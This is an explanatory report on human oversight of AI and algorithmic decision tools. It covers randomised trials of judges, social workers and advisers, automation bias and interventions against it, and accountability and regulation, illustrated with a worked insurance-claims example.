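A lenient judge will see more released defendants miss court or commit a new offence than a strict one, even if both predict equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 20% of those released miss court or reoffend. If releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have made that rate 17%, the judge's choices raised it by three percentage points.

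The judge will have detained some of those 80, so the outcomes for that group are missing. The court assigned cases almost at random among judges on the same shift, so the researchers could use results from more lenient judges. They extrapolated from judges who released most low-scoring defendants to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released them all.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, 10% did better than it, and nearly 70% would have improved their results by overriding it at random. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so an insurer that copied the method should be wary of using it to rank its handlers.

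These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County because the two studies measured different things. In Dane County, following the score alone led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, because the score's recommendations were harsher. Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in harshness by holding the release rate fixed, so they tested only who was better at ranking defendants by risk. Both results can hold, since a tool can rank cases well and still recommend action too often.

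### When local knowledge helps

The best judges in that study seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. They did not override it more often than the other judges, or for defendants who looked different on paper. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

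An insurance handler might raise the tool's suggested reserve because the house has a thatched roof, which the tool has no field for. That override adds relevant information. But if the handler raises the next ten reserves for kitchen fires because the last such fire unexpectedly cost £200,000, the overrides mostly add error.

People can also intervene in the wrong places. In Sele and Chugunova's study, monitors intervened less often on the least accurate recommendations. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who more often overrode test-based recommendations hired worse recruits.

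The child-protection experiment by Grimon and Mills had a better result. The trial covered 4,681 cases in a US county, where teams of about five social workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of removal to foster care, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions. The trial measured outcomes with hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family, so it avoided much of the problem of selective outcomes.

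Access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, but a broader index of harm fell by only 0.05 standard deviations. The overall rate of investigation did not change, so the teams seem to have helped by choosing different families to investigate, and not simply by investigating more of the children with high scores. They may have considered how much an investigation would help a child as well as how much danger the child was in. An investigation may add little for a high-risk child whom social workers already visit every week, but a great deal for a lower-risk child whose circumstances have just changed.

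The teams' notes suggest that the score, which summarised the family's history, freed them to discuss the new allegation and recent changes at home. Most of the gains were in complicated cases. The researchers could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated a range for how it would have performed. They concluded that workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have alone.

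College advisers also seem to use information that software lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at Georgia State University in which 520 of 1,037 students received intensive advising supported by algorithmic alerts. Those students had a 7% higher graduation rate after six years. The trial tested the whole programme, so it cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the five specially trained advisers. Georgia State was also the only one of 11 institutions in the wider trial to find significant benefits.

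To study the advisers' judgement, the researchers tested whether their choice of action was related to students' later results after allowing for the data an algorithm could have used. Five kinds of action were, and these made up about two-thirds of the advisers' actions. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. But this relationship does not prove that the actions helped. An adviser who sends students to a tutor may be good at recognising who will struggle, even if the tutoring is useless.

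### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of earlier experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. According to Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't*, teams did best at creative work such as producing text and images, while AI alone did better on decisions.

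Those averages describe older AI systems, and the balance changes as systems improve. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a person can correct at most five decisions in 100, and a few mistaken overrides will cancel the benefit. The relevant comparison also depends on the organisation's options. A court that must have a human judge needs to know whether advice improves the judge's decisions, even if the software would do better alone.

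Later field results are mixed. The Dane County judge did no better with the score, while the child-protection teams improved and probably outperformed the algorithm. Grimon and Mills think it helped that the workers had information the algorithm lacked, understood what went into its score and discussed cases as a group. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) emphasises feedback on outcomes, which can help people judge their own accuracy and the AI's. If so, a team's performance in its first week may be a poor guide to its performance a year later.

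### Effects of repeated use

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool. Users may become complacent, grow tired of alerts, or learn when to trust the advice. They may also get better or worse at working without it.

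The paper defines four effects. Suppose that, six months after launch, handlers who have never had the tool make 70 good decisions out of every 100. Those using it for the first time make 78, and those who have used it since launch make 74. Handlers who had the tool for six months and have just lost it make 65.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 78 − 70 = +8 |
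| Habituation | Six months' use against first use | 74 − 78 = −4 |
| Global | Six months' use against no use | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Skilling | Tool just removed against never used | 65 − 70 = −5 |

A one-day trial would show the benefit of eight decisions, but not that half of it later disappears. It also would not show the loss of skill, which the insurer might discover only when the tool broke down.

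Randomising case by case can also mislead, because the same handlers make decisions with and without the tool. By the sixth month, using the tool may have made their unaided decisions worse. If occasional use had the same effects as constant use, the trial would show a benefit of nine decisions (74 against 65) when the tool's real benefit was four. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that there is no such carry-over. A check in an earlier analysis of their trial found no sign of it, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the check may have lacked the power to detect it.

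Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to randomise people instead of cases. Some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Comparing these groups separates all four effects, but the estimates are less precise, so the design needs many participants. They demonstrate it with mathematics and simulations, and assume that the tool doesn't change during the study. If a supplier updated a language model halfway through, the insurer would struggle to tell changes in the handlers from changes in the model.

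### Designs for an ordinary organisation

An insurer can begin by running the tool on every claim and storing its estimates without showing them to anyone. Once the final costs are known, the insurer can compare the tool's accuracy with the handlers'. This does not yet test how handlers will use the advice.

It could then withhold the advice at random on small claims. Suppose the size of the error on claims under £5,000 varies with a standard deviation of £2,000. With 1,000 claims in each group, the difference in average error has a standard error of

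√(2,000² / 1,000 + 2,000² / 1,000) ≈ £89,

so the insurer could probably detect an improvement of £250. It should compare all the claims in the two groups, including those on which handlers never opened the estimate, because they may open it mainly on difficult claims.

Staggered introduction suits tools that are hard to switch on and off. If six teams receive the tool one at a time, two months apart and in random order, the insurer can compare teams with and without it during the same month, when they face the same weather and repair prices. With so few teams, the comparison is imprecise. If team averages differ by a standard deviation of £1,500 for reasons unrelated to the tool, comparing three teams with three others gives a standard error of at least £1,225, however many claims they handle. Comparing each team's change from its own earlier results would reduce this error. Because the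 first teams will have used the tool for longer, comparing them with later teams also gives some evidence of whether users become complacent or learn over time.

Testing is harder for a lender, because neither design shows whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its usual threshold and see who repays. But a default can damage a borrower's credit record and leave them in debt, so the loans would have to be small and affordable, and the lender should expect to bear the losses.

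Randomly withholding the tool's advice is easiest to justify when nobody yet knows whether the tool helps and the ordinary process is already acceptable. In the child-protection trial, workers kept all their usual information and full authority over every case, whether or not they could see the score. Hiding a warning already shown to prevent serious injuries would be much harder to justify. An organisation should therefore decide in advance how much evidence of benefit or harm would end the trial, and who will check for it while the trial is running.

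Staff should know about the trial, even though this may make them more careful than usual. Customers seldom get to choose whether they take part, which is another reason to start with decisions that are easy to correct, such as setting a reserve that a handler can revise the next week. However, results from small claims may not apply to large ones, where handlers take more time and the tool has fewer similar cases to learn from.

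## Changes to review that reduce unwarranted deference

If an insurer finds that its handlers follow the tool's advice on claims where they shouldn't, it can change how they review the advice as well as changing the tool. Some changes to review help people resist wrong advice, but they can also take time, annoy staff and make people ignore good advice. The insurer can test each change with the same kind of randomised trial it would use for the tool.

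### Recording an estimate first

Much of this research builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The paper calls these three designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they interrupt quick, automatic judgement.

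When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all meals, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without it. The three forcing designs, including deciding first and simply waiting, did not differ detectably. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

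Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites evidence that forcing can increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs. Professionals may need less forcing than the volunteers in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did a task like their usual work.

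Handlers making numerical estimates have a further reason to read the file before opening the tool. People who see a number early tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment with 312 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) compared showing a number before the information about a case with showing it afterwards. Estimates were 51% of the way from the number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% of the way when it came second. If a claim will cost £40,000 and the tool estimates £48,400, the same percentages would make a handler's estimate about £4,100 too high after seeing the tool's number first, and about £2,700 too high after reading the file first.

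Writing down an estimate might take two minutes per claim, or 67 hours a year for 2,000 claims. It adds much more time if the tool was supposed to save handlers from reading the file at all.

### Showing ranges and assumptions

Showing a rounded figure with a range instead of £48,400 avoids false precision. The screen could also state that the estimate assumes repair costs will rise by 10% a year for two years. A handler who knows that local repair costs are rising by 4% can then correct that assumption instead of guessing how much to take off the total.

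The evidence on showing uncertainty is inconsistent. Buçinca and colleagues found no detectable benefit from displaying the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, but *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that confidence information helped people match their reliance to whether the AI was right. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), some participants mistook the range around a forecast for the forecast itself. When asked which day was most uncertain, they often looked for the highest or lowest point of the shaded band showing the range instead of its widest part. An insurer should check that its handlers can explain what a range means before relying on ranges to change their decisions.

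Asking people to examine assumptions has uncertain benefits too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people assess documents drafted by an AI, some of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, participants answered questions about the assumptions in the AI's plan, considered what would happen if a step changed, did both, or did neither (the control group). The assumptions group missed errors least often, but its advantage over the control group could have been due to chance. But after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, its odds of a correct assessment were less than half those of the control group. The questions did not noticeably increase mental effort.

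### Giving a reason for accepting advice

Many organisations ask for a reason only when someone overrides a tool, which makes accepting its advice easier than rejecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If the insurer wants handlers to explain overrides, it should make accepting the advice take about as much effort.

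Requiring a reason for acceptance also makes it harder for handlers to defend a decision by saying only that the tool recommended it. They have to say why £48,400 suits this particular claim, perhaps by citing a repairer's quote. Gaube and colleagues include a written rationale in their template for human oversight, but do not test whether writing one improves decisions. Writing reasons for 2,000 claims would take 33 hours at a minute each, and handlers might soon paste in "agree with tool" every time.

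The insurer could ask for a reason only when the advice moves a handler's first estimate by more than 10%. The handler who went from £40,000 to £46,300 would have to give one. No reason would be required for the burst-pipe claim, where the handler went from £38,000 to £35,000, even though that reserve was £5,000 too low.

### Feedback and incentives

Feedback helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues distinguish good advisers from bad ones. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite research from 2003 in which information about an automated system's limits and errors helped people avoid both over-reliance and under-reliance. The insurer could send handlers a monthly summary that compares their first estimates and the tool's figures with the final costs of settled claims. The summary could also include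 recent invoices as an earlier check on prices. Summarising many claims is safer than reporting one memorable mistake, which could make handlers distrust a good tool.

Staff may resist feedback that exposes their errors. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 157 people received course schedules from an academic adviser. They trusted the adviser less after an error, even though someone always corrected it before the schedule was final. An AI that visibly caught the error gained no trust. If staff expect managers to react the same way, they may hide corrections, so keeping this feedback out of performance appraisals may help.

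Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to check AI advice. Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested payment without feedback. Participants were asked six questions about obscure visual details in films and could decline to answer. The AI nearly always got these questions wrong. With payment, participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

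In an experiment with 843 people that reminded participants of the payment before each question, the results were as follows.

| | AI available, no payment | AI available, payment | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 11% | 16% | 28% | 27% |
| Declined to answer | 2% | 8% | 32% | 41% |

Payment reduced the number of times people asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, but did not bring their accuracy close to that of people without the AI. Letting people choose whether to see the advice was not enough to protect them. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiment cannot show whether payment would also discourage people from using good advice.

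An insurer could let handlers mark a claim as "cannot estimate" and pass it to a senior colleague. Any bonus should depend on a handler's average error over many claims. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, so a bonus for accuracy may achieve little if handlers must also close 12 claims a day.

### Planting known errors

An insurer can test whether handlers check the tool by giving them cases that the insurer knows the tool got wrong. It could take a settled claim, replace the tool's estimate with one based on an old price table, and put the claim in a handler's queue. If the insurer tells the handler the result soon afterwards, the handler gets feedback that might take a year to arrive on a real claim.

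*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how reliably people who review AI agents' work at AI companies catch problems, and says that no such test of these reviewers has been made public. It describes a similar system in medical laboratories, which must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking the share of planted faults that reviewers catch. It also recommends comparing how often reviewers override a system with how often it is wrong, since someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate is not really reviewing it.

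If the insurer plants 40 wrong estimates in a year and handlers catch ten, the catch rate is 25%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That result is useful for judging a department, but not for ranking ten handlers who each received four tests. The insurer should also plant 40 good estimates, because otherwise a handler who rejected everything would get a perfect score. At half an hour each, the 80 tests would take 40 hours, compared with the 333 hours a year the tool might save.

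Staff should know that some claims are tests, but not which ones. The insurer must also remove the test reserves before they reach its accounts. If planted errors are much more common or obvious than real ones, handlers may become too suspicious or learn to look for the wrong signs.

### Explanations and evidence

An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive because a language model can write equally fluent reasons for a good estimate and a bad one. Checking those reasons takes effort, so people may treat the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem oneself. Three paragraphs about repair inflation don't meet that condition if the handler would have to research prices to check them.

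Sources seem to help more than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources encouraged people to accept right ones and reject wrong ones. But sources only help if people look at them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which participants opened linked sources only 22–28% of the time.

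In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict on a factual claim, where participants could open it with a click. The 208 participants rated the evidence the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less when they also had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed weak. For the burst-pipe claim, the most useful addition to the screen might have been the date of the price table, which the handler could have checked in seconds.

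### Second opinions from other AI systems

A second AI system can expose an error only if it does not make the same one. Hill points out that different systems may reuse the same data or the same framing of a problem. Their agreement can then make a wrong figure look more reliable.

Adding a second AI may also leave people just as dependent on AI. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made numerical forecasts and revised them after seeing advice. When a company's AI was the only adviser, they gave its advice a weight of 0.65. When they also saw advice from a personal AI, the weights were 0.37 for the company's AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for their own forecast. The second AI therefore reduced the weight people gave the company's AI, but barely changed the weight they gave their own forecasts.

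With those weights, a handler who starts at £40,000 and sees estimates of £48,400 and £42,000 would settle on about £43,700. If both estimates are £48,400, the handler would settle on £45,460, the same as with only one system, so the second estimate helps in this example only if it differs from the first.

*More Isn't Always Better* tested panels of one, three and five AIs. Participants made 50 yes-or-no predictions about people's income, reoffending or interest in a second date, first alone and then with advice. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Three AIs led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. On income, for example, average accuracy rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three. Five AIs gave no significant improvement over one on any task.

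Whether the AIs agreed had a larger effect. The table gives the range across the three tasks for panels of three.

| | All three AIs agreed | One AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Person kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | 21–42% | 60–75% |
| Person switched to the right answer when the majority was right | 54–90% | 31–46% |

A dissenting AI helped people resist a wrong majority, but it also made them less likely to follow a right one. When people initially disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy was no higher with one dissenting AI than with none. The researchers did not randomly assign disagreement, and the AIs probably disagreed more on difficult cases, so the dissent may not explain the whole difference.

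A second AI can also confirm a person's mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from AI help overall, but 64.5% when one AI agreed with their wrong answer. An insurer might get more from a second system by giving it different information, such as recent invoices, and sending claims to a senior handler when the two estimates differ widely.

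### When less deference makes decisions worse

The results from Buçinca and colleagues show how reducing deference can cancel its own benefit. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, which was a quarter of the time. Since overall accuracy rose by only one point, accuracy when the AI was right must have fallen by about five:

(0.25 × 19) − (0.75 × 5) ≈ 1 percentage point.

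If the same effects applied to a tool that was right 95% of the time, forcing would make decisions worse:

(0.05 × 19) − (0.95 × 5) ≈ −4 percentage points.

With these figures, forcing helps only if the tool is right less than about 79% of the time. The calculation uses rounded averages and counts all errors equally, so the threshold is only illustrative. An insurer might still accept slightly lower accuracy on ordinary claims to avoid a few very expensive mistakes. But slowing people down on every claim becomes harder to justify as a tool improves.

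### Directing attention to the right cases

Checking everything can use up the time a tool was supposed to save. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves, which removed the efficiency gain and left them feeling mainly negative about the task. Other approaches included looking for unusual answers and for students to whom the AI had given too few points to pass.

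Suppose senior handlers have 100 hours a year to review 2,000 claims, of which 100 contain serious errors. If they review every claim, they have three minutes for each. They will probably approve most routinely, and might catch 20 errors. The insurer could instead select 300 claims with high stakes, unusual inputs or a large gap between the handler's first estimate and the tool's. Suppose these contain 60 of the errors. If the insurer adds 100 random claims from the other 1,700, the reviewers have 15 minutes for each of the 400 claims. If this is enough time to catch 80% of errors, they will find about 48 in the selected claims and two in the random ones.

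Organisations should select claims for review based on how much a review could save as well as how likely an error is. A claim with a 2% chance of a £200,000 error has an expected cost of £4,000, while one with a 20% chance of a £1,500 error has an expected cost of £300. Reviewers should usually check the larger claim first, even though the smaller one is ten times as likely to be wrong.

Reviewing the random claims can reveal errors that the selection rule misses. On the burst-pipe claim, the handler first estimated £38,000 and the tool estimated £34,000, a gap of about 11%. A rule that selected gaps above 25% would miss this claim and others like it. If reviewers found two errors among the 100 random claims, that would suggest, very roughly, 34 errors among all 1,700 claims that the rule passed over. Reviewers should not know which claims are random, or they may check them less carefully.

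The amount of review a tool needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of cases for the first system and 29.6% for the second. A likely reason is that the second system's errors were easier to identify in advance.

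### What a reviewer needs

According to Gaube and colleagues, to notice a problem people must have the relevant information, see it in time and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, they need authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be practical in the time available. For a claims handler, these conditions amount to five needs, each of which the insurer can check.

| Need | How it can be missing | What the insurer can check |
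|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen hides the age of the price table | Whether handlers can find the date and assumptions behind an estimate |
| Time | A handler has three minutes for a claim that needs 15 | Actual review times, compared with the time a careful review takes |
| Skill | A new handler cannot tell what a repair should cost | Accuracy on settled claims without the tool |
| Authority | Every override needs a manager's approval | Whether handlers can change a figure before it takes effect |
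| Motive | Bonuses depend only on speed | Whether careful handlers lose pay or status |

The burst-pipe handler had the authority to change the estimate but did not know that the prices were out of date. More training or a larger bonus would not have supplied that information. Time also matters, even for skilled reviewers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, wrong AI advice led people into errors about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but the results suggest that it made them more severe.

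*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has been trained and has a button to stop the system, but only a test can show whether the reviewer notices a wrong estimate and does something about it.

Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found that having two designated overseers created a risk that neither would take responsibility. An insurer that asks both a handler and a manager to approve a reserve could have the same problem, because each may rely on the other to catch mistakes.

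## Who is accountable for an AI-assisted decision

The insurer has to decide who is accountable for what, so that a handler and a manager do not rely on each other. Accountability can mean making the decision, keeping the tool fit for use, independently checking both the decision and the tool, or compensating anyone harmed. The handler of the burst-pipe claim made the decision by entering £35,000, but did not choose to keep last year's price table and would not personally compensate a customer who lost money because of it.

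### Seven roles in one claim

The handler decides each claim under the claims director's rules on training, time and approval limits. The handler is therefore accountable for the judgement on each file, and the director, as decision owner, for the pattern across all 2,000 claims. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Role | Answerable for | On the burst-pipe claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | The judgement on this claim, given the file and what the screen shows | Explaining why £35,000 suited this file |
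| Claims director (decision owner) | How handlers use the advice, and whether they have the time and training to question it | Finding out whether reserves on similar claims were too low |
| Tool owner | The tool's inputs, versions, known limits and accuracy | Replacing last year's price table |
| Risk function | Independent challenge to the tool and to the way staff use it | Comparing a sample of estimates with recent invoices |
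| Internal audit | Whether the other checks took place and worked | Asking for evidence of that comparison |
| Security team | Access, integrity and logs | Confirming that nobody had altered the table, and keeping the log |
| Vendor | Whatever the contract promises | Supplying new prices, if the contract requires it |

None of the seven would normally compensate a customer directly. The insurer owes that money as a company, whichever role failed, and may then try to recover some of it from the vendor.

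It is also easy to misjudge who loses money when a reserve is too low. The repairs cost the same whatever the handler wrote down, so a reserve that is £5,000 too low causes a loss only through later decisions that rely on it. If the handler treats £35,000 as the value of the claim and the customer accepts that amount, the customer is £5,000 short. If the insurer sets next year's premiums using reserves that are £10 million too low in total, the insurer bears the loss.

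### When everyone relies on someone else

Everyone in the table could act sensibly and still miss the error, because nobody compares an estimate with a repairer's invoice. The handler assumes that an approved tool uses current prices. The tool owner expects the vendor to update the price table, but the contract leaves that to the insurer. The risk function tested the tool before launch and expects the tool owner to monitor it afterwards. Internal audit finds a signed validation certificate, the security team finds no tampering, and the claims director sees that most handlers use the tool.

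Adding more people can make this worse. Suppose a handler, a manager and a risk analyst would each catch half of such errors if they knew nobody else was checking, and that their misses are independent. If all three keep up that effort, only 0.5³ = 12.5% of errors get past them. If each relaxes because of the others and catches only 10%, 0.9³ ≈ 73% get past, compared with 50% for one careful person working alone.

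The insurer can close the gap by assigning a specific check to a named person, such as having the tool owner compare the price table with 20 new invoices every month. If single invoices typically differ from the table by 25%, the average difference across 20 invoices has a standard error of 25 / √20 ≈ 5.6 percentage points. The 18% rise in repair prices would stand out because it is about three times the standard error.

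The risk function could repeat the comparison every quarter on invoices it chooses itself. Internal audit could then check that both comparisons took place and led to action. The claims director also needs the results to decide what to do about the reserves that handlers have already set.

### US guidance on models

US bank supervisors have described a similar division of work since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. In its notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The guidance is for banks, but an insurer could use the same roles.

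Under SR 26-2, model risk includes the financial harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve notes that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misuse it. To manage this risk, a bank has to examine how staff use a model's scores as well as the scores themselves.

The guidance relies heavily on "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change. A reviewer needs all three, because a colleague of the tool owner may understand the model but hesitate to criticise it, and an outside consultant may be independent but unable to make anyone replace the price table.

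The agencies also recommend outcomes analysis, and suggest using it to test expert judgement when a model relies heavily on that judgement. They advise banks to name who does each job over a model's life, and to watch for conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. Internal audit judges whether these practices work, generally without repeating the validation.

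The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies state that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though they can still act if poor model management results in a breach of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model and its use.

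SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic, fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, generative AI and AI agents. The guidance would therefore apply to an estimate of £48,400 from a bank's statistical model but not to the same figure from a language model, even though the bank would probably know less about how wrong the language model's figure might be. The agencies say that a bank's existing risk management should determine the controls for systems outside the guidance. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to work out many AI problems for themselves.

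### The Comptroller's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 2026) announced a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general, so the framework also covers ordinary systems. It applies mainly to generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars, and human oversight and cybersecurity each appear twice.

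| Pillar | Components |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
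| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, third-party and vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. A simple program that can start payments might need tighter limits than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework with several components that resemble the roles in the claims example. Under the framework, a bank may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. It may also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.

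The word "may" is deliberate, because the framework creates no new requirements. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that departing from the framework does not by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", a supervisor's formal notice of a problem that a bank must fix. Since 2 November 2026, examiners have been able to issue one only for an actual breach of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk.

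In the framework's example risk tiers, a tool's tier can depend heavily on human review. In Crowell & Moring's summary, AI-assisted underwriting falls in the second-highest of four tiers, which includes tools whose advice strongly influences decisions. The next tier down covers reversible decisions where a person must approve the output and the data are less sensitive. A bank could therefore justify lighter controls by citing a reviewer who in practice approves nearly every output.

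The OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". Crowell & Moring suggest keeping records of approvals and interventions to show whether oversight works. An approval alone does not show whether a loan officer read the file, so the bank should also record the officer's first judgement.

### What the vendor answers for

An organisation that buys a tool remains responsible for the decisions its staff make with it. Under SR 26-2, banks should validate and monitor a vendor's model even if the vendor keeps the code secret, and should justify any changes they make to it to suit their business. An insurer can do much of this without the code by running settled claims through the tool.

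The contract determines what the vendor owes. According to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework encourages banks to consider whether their contracts cover model errors and harm to customers, require advance notice of important changes, and let the bank test or stop the system. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) recommends setting testable limits, including the exact point at which an AI agent must stop and ask a person.

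The insurer would do better with a clause that forbids estimates from a price table more than six months old and requires the tool to refer any building over 250 square metres to a handler, because it could check both requirements from the log. A promise of "accurate estimates" would be hard to enforce, because any single estimate can be wrong by chance.

Even if the vendor has clearly breached its contract, the insurer may have to pay most of the compensation. Suppose the contract made the vendor responsible for the price table, and 400 customers each accepted £5,000 too little because the table was out of date. The insurer owes them £2 million. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of £300,000, the insurer must pay the other £1.7 million itself.

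The insurer's own liability cover may not fill that gap. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies left significant gaps. The growth rate alone is a poor guide to how likely any one company is to be sued, because there were probably very few such lawsuits in 2021.

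The insurer must also find the 400 customers. Legal 500 describes the OCC's framework for remedying customers' losses after an AI error, which involves identifying everyone affected, assessing each person's loss, and having someone independent verify that the work is complete. This would be difficult if the insurer had deleted the only record of which claims used the old prices.

### Duties in the EU and the UK

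The EU's AI Act creates binding duties on human oversight, but they do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

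The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Reserving for property claims is not listed. Tools in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

*Article 14* applies mainly to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits and watch for faults. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

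Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, a minimum that would be too short for a claim that settles after a year. The July amendments softened a general duty to promote AI literacy among staff, but Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that they left Article 26's specific requirements on competence and training in place.

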